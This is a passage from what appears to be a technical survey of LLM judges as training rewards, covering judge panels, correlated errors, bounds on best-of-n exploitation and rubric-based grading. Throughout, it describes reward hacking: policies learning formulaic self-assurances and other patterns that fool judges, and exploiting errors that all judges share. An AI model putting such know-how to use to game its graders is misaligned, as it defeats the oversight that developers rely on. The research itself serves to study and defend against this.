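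Prompted judges make it easy to combine models from different developers, trained on different data. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared a panel of three fairly small models (Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI) with the much larger GPT-4. They measured how well the panel and GPT-4 each agreed with human graders on three sets of factual questions, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

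| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Haiku alone | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also came closer to the human ranking of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.817 for GPT-4. Individual judges tended to overrate their own answers, and pooling reduced this bias. GPT-4 did worse partly because of its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. Haiku alone did nearly as well as the panel, so most of the gain on these questions came from replacing GPT-4 rather than from combining judges.

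Verga and colleagues graded answers only from models that had never been trained against the panel, so their results do not show how well it would withstand optimization. High agreement among the judges doesn't show this either. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to grade diagnoses, and its scores generally agreed well with those of medical experts. The three judges agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the mean. If judges agreed this closely during training, taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement would make little difference to the combined score.

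Few published experiments train a policy against a panel of judges from several model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) does so on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Its method, RLME, asks a judge whether the answer is correct and uses the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "yes" as the reward. When the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to what training on the correct answers achieved. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was right.

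The researchers then added three judges with fixed weights, from the Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo families, and averaged the four logarithms. The reward curve became noticeably smoother. As before, accuracy improved at first but collapsed with extended training. The policy had learned patterns of argument that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong.

The failure matters more because averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule. If three judges give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. One firm objection could therefore greatly reduce a response's reward.

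The panel could also have been stronger. One of the four judges was the policy itself, whose weights changed throughout training, and policies trained on SmolLM3 alone had already begun to lose accuracy in a shorter run. Rentschler and Roberts tried only this panel and did not try taking the minimum of the judges' scores. A panel of larger judges that excludes the policy might last longer, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to last indefinitely.

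A small number of known answers helped more than the additional judges. Rentschler and Roberts returned to using the policy as the only judge, but showed it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%. Developers with even a few reliable answers should probably use them before adding more judges, though many tasks that need a judge have no such answers.

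### The running cost of each added judge

When a developer combines scores, each additional judge has to read every response. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used small runs of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so each judge in such a run would have to score 76,800 responses. A run of 1,200 steps, the longest that Liu and colleagues used, would need four times as many calls with the same number of responses per step.

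The price of judging depends mostly on the size of the models used. In 2024, the three models in the panel of Verga and colleagues together cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. If each judgment takes 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output, judging 76,800 responses would have cost about $129 with the panel and about $1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Prices have changed since, but several small judges can still be cheaper than one large one.

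Judges can run in parallel, so adding one need not lengthen a training step unless it is slower than the rest. But even a single remote judge can cause delays. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training language models to use tools, uses its hosted judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every response in GRPO adds a large delay for a small gain in signal. For training, it offers a compact classifier instead.

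The benefit of adding judges grows more slowly than the compute needed to run them. Coste and colleagues found that going from three reward models to four improved results noticeably, but going from four to five helped very little in most cases.

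## Why errors shared by judges limit an ensemble

Averaging judges' scores does not remove the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab work out how much error remains after averaging and how far a search over candidates can exploit it.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose the errors in J judges' scores all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The judges err independently when ρ = 0 and all make the same error on every response when ρ = 1.

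The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) ordered pairs, which contribute ρσ² each on average. Dividing the sum of the errors by J to get their mean divides the variance by J²:

variance of the mean error = (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) / J² = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

With independent errors this is σ²/J, so ten judges have a tenth of one judge's variance. With a positive ρ the variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges the developer adds. The number of independent judges that would have the same variance is

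effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for samples of people. As J grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.4, four judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, ten are worth 2.2, and no panel is worth more than 2.5.

### What a search can do with the remaining error

Best-of-n favours candidates whose errors happen to be large and positive. The average error over all candidates therefore matters less than the largest ones.

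Let v be the variance of the panel's mean error among responses to one prompt. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with variance v. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds t is then at most exp(−t²/2v). For K candidates, the chance that any of them exceeds t is at most K times as large, and this becomes small only once t is above √(2v log K). The same reasoning limits how far the selected answer's score overstates its quality:

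expected overstatement ≤ offset + √(2v log K)

The offset is the same error for every response to the prompt, so it does not affect which one wins. Afrin and Shihab also show that the expected loss in quality, compared with the best candidate in the search, is at most twice the square-root term.

The bound gives a rough estimate of how many candidates it takes to game a panel. The figures below are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. They assume σ = 1 and ignore the offset. For one judge, v is 1 and the bound at 32 candidates is about 2.63. For four judges with ρ = 0.55, v is about 0.66 and the bound reaches 2.63 at about 187 candidates. If the four judges erred independently, v would be 0.25 and reaching 2.63 would take about one million candidates.

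The effective number of judges is the exponent here. With four independent judges, the figure is 32^4, or about 1 million candidates. With four judges worth only 1.5 independent ones, it is 32^1.5, or about 180. Even an unlimited number of judges with ρ = 0.55 would only increase it to about 545.

This calculation compares upper bounds under idealized assumptions, so it does not predict when a real policy would start gaming the panel. In simulations with normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the actual overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound. Real judges may make large errors more often than the assumptions allow, and measuring the variance would not show this. The bound also applies only if the limits on the errors hold as the search reacts to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab say this can fail when the policy changes during training, so the result suits best-of-n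 better than reinforcement learning.

### Two tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab's comparison of combination rules, in which none beat the plain mean, was part of a larger audit. They drew up to 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems from a model with 360 million parameters. Five judges scored the solutions, and the researchers evaluated all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full set. Testing every panel on the same solutions separates the effect of a panel's size from the effect of which judges are in it.

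On the test problems, the full panel chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also cut the overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The gain in correct answers is small and uncertain, partly because the generator rarely solved a problem. Even so, 41% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, and choosing by the plain mean found one for only 10% of the test problems.

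A separate audit used reward models from three families as judges and a reward model from a fourth family as the reference for quality. A panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, or a ρ of roughly 0.55. Replacing one judge with the panel reduced the overstatement at 32 candidates from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss in quality against the best candidate fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The audit tested only a few panels, so some of the improvement may come from the particular judges added.

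### How strongly judges' errors correlate

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among the errors of nine prompted models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

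The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

Hard pairs, on which all the judges could fail without sharing a bias, explain little of the shortfall on this dataset. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about a pair, accounted for at most 13.5% of it. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels on three datasets of this kind, but that comparison is biased in people's favor because a mistake shared by most of them would count as the right answer.

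Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, which is closer to what a training judge does. The panel was worth 1.99 judges there. It was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, though a developer would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling product data for online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. In the table, the correlations for these ten judges and the four reward models are calculated from their effective numbers using the formula.

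| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 prompted models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 9 prompted models, RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 21 judge configurations, product data | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 reward models, best-of-n | 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Choosing judges from different developers gives an ensemble only limited protection against shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Even a correlation of 0.34 limits a panel to the equivalent of about three independent judges. Kohli found a smaller difference, with about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Each of the three most correlated pairs in that study combined judges from different developers, and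 the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Changing the instructions did not help either. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left Kohli's effective number almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. Its data included 71 models from the Helm leaderboard, tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two of these models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

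The researchers then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models went with higher agreement. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer and about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a second leaderboard with 349 open models, agreement was 6.6 points higher for a shared developer, 7.6 for a shared architecture and about 5 when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both leaderboards, even when their developers differed.

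Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike even if their errors have nothing in common. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

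similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers calculate chance agreement from the two models' accuracies and the number of options. They calculate observed agreement from the probabilities the models give each option, and they count two different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

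The cause is unclear. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different network architecture did not seem enough to break it. The models in both studies are now old. The newer models Kohli tested also had strongly correlated errors, but on other tasks, so we can't tell from these studies whether correlation has kept rising.

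Stronger judges can form a safer panel even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose four judges have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.4, which gives a v of 0.55. If four stronger judges have σ² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.6, v is 0.35. But a single stronger judge has a v of 0.5, which is already below the weaker panel's. As judges improve and their errors become more correlated, a panel therefore offers less of an advantage over its best member.

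A judge can also share errors with the policy it grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. A policy from the same family as its judge may therefore start training with mistakes that the judge already accepts.

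### Failures of the whole panel at once

Panels with the same average correlation between pairs of judges can differ in how often all their judges fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of all responses, and any two of them err independently. In one pattern, a quarter of the responses fool all three judges, and each remaining quarter fools only one, a different judge each time. In another, a quarter fool nobody, and each remaining quarter fools only two, a different pair each time. Any two judges' errors are uncorrelated in both patterns, but only the first contains responses that fool the whole panel.

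*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures its effect. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers and checked the answers with a program. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. Chen tested the models as problem solvers, and they might fail together more or less often as judges.

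This gap matters more in training than in evaluation, because the policy learns to produce more of the responses that every judge scores too highly. An effective number measured on ordinary responses may therefore overstate how much protection the ensemble still gives late in training. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something similar when their policies learned habits that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded.

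### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

A developer might hope to catch such responses by watching how much the judges disagree. To see why this fails, split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is specific to that judge. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

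The shared error c raises or lowers all the judges' scores for a response equally, so it drops out of the variance between them.

A panel whose judges disagree less can be more exploitable. For example, in a panel of four judges with error variance σ² = 1 and error correlation ρ = 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.675 and the variance of the mean error is 0.325. If ρ is 0.9 instead, the disagreement falls to 0.075, but the variance rises to 0.925. Disagreement is then nine times lower, while the variance that a search can exploit is almost three times higher.

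No statistic computed from the scores alone can separate an answer's quality from an error that all the judges share. If three judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity exists for any panel unless the developer adds an assumption or outside evidence about quality.

Disagreement among judges still helps identify less reliable verdicts. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. But if the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%. Training a policy against the panel would probably make unanimous approval even less reliable.

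### Adding an assumption or an outside check

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared bias by adding an assumption. One version of their method examines how the judges' scores vary together over many responses. It separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them, and assumes that the strongest factor is quality. It then weights each judge by how strongly its scores reflect that factor. On a collection of peer reviews, one of the other factors correlated with review length (0.49), a plausible sign of a shared bias.

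With 11 to 20 judges, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. On the dataset with that largest reduction, its error was about 9% lower than that of a plain average. Zhao and colleagues also tested six kinds of answer meant to fool judges. CARE eliminated wrong acceptances of two kinds, but still accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time.

The assumption that quality is the strongest shared factor seems most doubtful during training. If a policy's answers come to differ mainly in a feature that all judges overrate, CARE could mistake that feature for quality. CARE was also among the methods that did not detectably beat the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's audit. When the assumption may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor, which again relies on evidence from outside the ensemble.

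The best outside evidence comes from a different kind of process, such as checking an answer against a known solution or running a program's tests. A gold judge is a weaker check because it makes errors too. If it rates a response too low, every judge on the panel appears to have rated it too high, so independent noise in the gold judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. This affects Afrin and Shihab's estimate that four reward models are worth 1.5, since they measured it against a single reference model. Independent noise in that model would make the panel look worse than it is, while errors it shares with the panel would make the panel look better.

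Two references can correct for the noise if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626, and two together gave 0.623. Real references may not have independent errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K. On open-ended prompts, where developers most need a judge, the correlation was −0.21, so the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

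A formal guarantee also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to certify a limit on the exploitable error on GSM8K, where they could check the answers. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for statistical uncertainty was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017, so the limit was useless. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

For everyday use, a developer can reserve outside checks for the cases where the judges are most likely to be wrong together. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims. It tests whether a panel's members miss the same false claims, and checks the panel's riskier approvals against evidence.

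## Splitting a judgment into written criteria

If every judge on a panel overrates confident answers, adding another judge with the same bias will not correct the error. With a rubric, each judge checks the response against criteria specific to the prompt instead of grading it as a whole. For a question about burns, one criterion might be that the answer recommends cooling the skin under running water, and a confident tone does not help an answer meet it.

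### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write the criteria by hand. Physicians wrote the 48,000 criteria in HealthBench, and each conversation has its own set, as Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,645 conversations, the annotator who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, so that the criteria would match what that annotator wanted. Other people then reviewed the rubrics over several rounds.

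Training takes thousands of prompts, so developers usually have a language model write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model each question with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). Other methods show the model several sample responses and ask it what separates the good ones from the bad.

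Rubrics written by models can be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics from three models with versions that people had revised. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, which suggests that the models wrote some criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

A model may also turn a faulty question into a faulty rubric. One published example from Gunjal and colleagues' science data asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled "emulsifiers") affect solubility. Its rubric gives a weight of 4 out of 5 to explaining what immulcifiers do. An answer could earn those points by inventing an explanation and might lose them by pointing out the mistake.

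### From marks to a score

The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, either in a separate call for each one or, as Yang and colleagues do it, in a single call for the whole list. A common way to combine the marks is

score = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all absolute weights

Suppose someone asks how to treat a mild burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, 2 for advising a loose covering, and −4 for claiming that butter helps the burn heal. The absolute values of these weights add up to 14. The last column in the table shows the scores if the developer leaves out the negative criterion, which reduces the total to 10.

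| Response | Score | Score without the negative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three desired criteria, no false claim | 14/14 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Meets the first two, no false claim | 12/14 = 0.86 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Meets all three, recommends butter | 10/14 = 0.71 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

Without the negative criterion, the response that recommends butter loses no points for the false claim, so it ties with the best response and scores higher than an accurate one that leaves out the covering.

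An empty response scores 4/14 under the full rubric because it avoids the false claim. This does no harm in GRPO, which uses only the differences between responses' scores. Those differences are the same whether a response gains 4 points for avoiding the claim or loses 4 for making it.

A sum also doesn't show which criteria a response met. In the example, a response that advises only cool water earns 5 points, and so does one that leaves out the water but mentions the doctor and the covering. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model of the kind used to score exams. The model estimates a response's quality from the whole pattern of marks, taking into account how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. It assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality.

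Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose a grade from 1 to 10. This "implicit" method gave their best results overall and avoids setting weights by hand. But it gives the judge back some of the freedom that splitting the judgment was meant to remove, because nobody can see how the judge got from the criteria to the grade.

### What the split blocks and what it leaves open

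A judge that gives only an overall grade can miss gross failures. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to translate a short greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. When the same model checked whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the greeting accurately, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

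Specific questions seem to help weaker judges most. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge for training, adding rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, adding them raised the score only from 24.9% to 25.0%.

Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics make grading more reliable and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. That is reasonable for stylistic tricks, because self-praise, flattery and attractive formatting earn no marks if no criterion mentions them and the judge sticks to the list. However, each mark is still a model's judgment, and the judge may accept a vague phrase as satisfying a precise requirement.

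Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly would not protect qualities that the rubric omits. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in rubrics studied by Mahmoud and colleagues, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something. Such a rubric mostly rewards a policy for adding material and gives it little reward for leaving anything out, and policies do exploit this.

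### Rubrics and checklists in training

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best rubric method outperformed training on plain grades from 1 to 10, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt.

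In another experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

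A rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and a rubric based on the reference answer added 12.0. Some of the gain from the rubric alone probably came from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of splitting the judgment.

The policy scored 37.2% with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Inconsistent wording may also have contributed. Some of their published pitfalls describe a mistake and others describe avoiding one, so a "yes" can mean either that the response made the mistake or that it avoided it. The runs also lasted only 300 steps, and a negative criterion matters most once a policy has started to exploit its absence.

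The study measured final quality and did not test resistance to long optimization. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the gain there could partly reflect habits that this model overrates. The multiple-choice questions largely avoid that problem because they have known answers, but the gain on them was much smaller.

Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 user instructions. For each instruction, four small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model listed the ways a response could fail and gave each a weight from 0 to 100. The same large model then graded pairs of responses from the model being trained on every checklist item. It graded each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the grades to reduce random variation. If a short program could check the item exactly, they averaged in the program's result too.

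They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The table compares checklist training with two alternatives: the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, and Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

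| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 |

Only the checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The comparison with the same judge is the most useful because the training recipe and judging model are the same and only the checklist differs. The paper's title overstates the result, though, since Skywork did better on both general conversation benchmarks. Grading all the pairs took about four days on eight H100 processors. Using five grades per item instead of 25 cut the time by 55% and kept much of the benefit.

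This experiment also tested final quality, with even less optimization pressure than in the study by Gunjal and colleagues. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the policy never wrote new responses for the judge during training and could not search for the judge's errors.

### Telling excellent answers from very good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did test longer training in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that over-optimization happens mainly because judges cannot distinguish excellent answers from very good ones.

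Their argument starts from the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength β. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Suppose the starting model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let q(u) be the true quality of responses that score u. Then the new policy's expected quality is

∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du, with both integrals from 0 to 1

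With β = 0.1, the highest-scoring tenth of responses gets 63% of the weight in this average, and the lower-scoring half gets less than 1%. Errors among high-scoring responses therefore matter far more than errors among low-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that under moderate optimization, a judge still leads to nearly the best possible policy if it ranks only the best tenth of responses correctly. If a judge ranks the best responses in reverse, the policy does well at first and gets worse as optimization continues.

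The theory assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers must receive the same score. It therefore leaves out judges that prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and such preferences are a common cause of reward hacking. The theory shows why judging the best answers accurately matters, but it doesn't show that policies usually go wrong because the judge confuses excellent answers with very good ones.

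To make each rubric more accurate for the best answers, the researchers refined it repeatedly. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version from the prompt. The researchers used this rubric to score a pool of answers from strong models, then had GPT-4.1 add or change criteria to separate the two highest-scoring answers. They repeated the process with the new rubric.

In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both scored 18 out of 20, so GRPO would have treated them the same. The refined rubric added criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for mentioning other nerves the clot could affect. The answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. But both new criteria also reward saying more, which could encourage longer answers.

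The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, was trained with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini grading its answers against the criteria. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First version, from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
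| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four strong pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four strong pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

An ordinary reward model trained on the starting policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. The unrefined rubric did no better, so the quality of the criteria mattered more than having a rubric. Strong models' answers were less useful for training the reward model. Adding them to its training data raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score barely changed, at 0.303. Zhang and colleagues think the reward model had learned superficial features of the stronger answers.

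In longer runs on medical and financial questions, policies trained on the initial rubric, or on one refined with a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with varied strong answers went much longer before declining, but they too were eventually over-optimized. This is direct evidence that better criteria can delay reward hacking.

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so a preference built into the criteria could also count as quality in the evaluation. The decline is more convincing because it also appeared on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics.

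The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested how often the rubrics picked the answer that GPT-4.1 preferred from two strong answers, counting ties as errors. Refinement with four strong pairs raised the rate from 40.3% to 49.2%. The rubrics refined with varied answers trained the better policy but reached only 47.9%. The difference is small, but refinement may improve more than accuracy on strong answers.

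### Rubrics that make a judge less accurate

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked two judges to pick the better of two responses, with and without rubrics. They used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench and about 10,000 human preferences from the PPE collection. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

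| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with eight sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Judges were much more accurate when the rubrics were also based on sample responses, but still less accurate than without a rubric in three of the four settings.

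Shen and colleagues blame criteria that are too general, overlap with one another or favor the wrong response. Their remedy, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), works in four steps:

1. A model proposes criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample responses.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. The method discards criteria that overlap with others, or that favor a weak model's response over a strong model's.
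4. After 15 rejected proposals, it stops and sets the weights so that groups of related criteria do not count too heavily.

On JudgeBench, this increased the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20. The third step could also remove a sound criterion, such as brevity, if the weaker model happens to do better on it.

Overlapping criteria limit a rubric in the same way that shared errors limit a panel of judges. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of picking the wrong response is at most

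exp(−½ × (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion favors the better response, and Σ records how the criteria's errors vary together. If all the criteria are equally informative and have equal weights, their number matters only through the effective number, calculated as for a panel of judges. Twenty criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 are then worth only 2.3 independent ones.

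Shen and colleagues also used RRD to train two policies. The reward for Qwen3-4B rose by about 150% to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods, including that of Zhang and colleagues. A larger rise in reward is not evidence that RRD is harder to game. The policies also improved on separate benchmarks, but the researchers did not test whether the gains would last with longer training.

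*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes an independent attempt to reproduce RRD from its paper, without the original code. The reproduction reached 57.6% accuracy on another benchmark, RubricBench. Building rubrics for 1,147 prompts took more than 273,000 judgments of sample responses, or about 238 per prompt. A developer would do this only once for each prompt, before training starts, but 20,000 prompts would require nearly five million judgments.

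### Answers that only the judge can see

A judge that can't determine the right answer may accept a confident wrong one. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the judge a reference answer or other source material that is hidden from the policy. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a reference answer alone helped almost as much as a rubric written without a reference answer.

A rubric can include the same information. Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to put the facts into the criteria. For example, a criterion should require the response to name Ottawa as the capital of Canada, not merely to name the capital. The judge then only has to compare the response with the criterion. Other claims in the response remain unchecked unless the judge has further material to compare them with.

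*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the judge only the context it needs for each criterion, because extra material can create unintended shortcuts. It also uses exact checks by a program wherever possible, which leaves fewer decisions for the policy to influence.

### Criteria against known exploits

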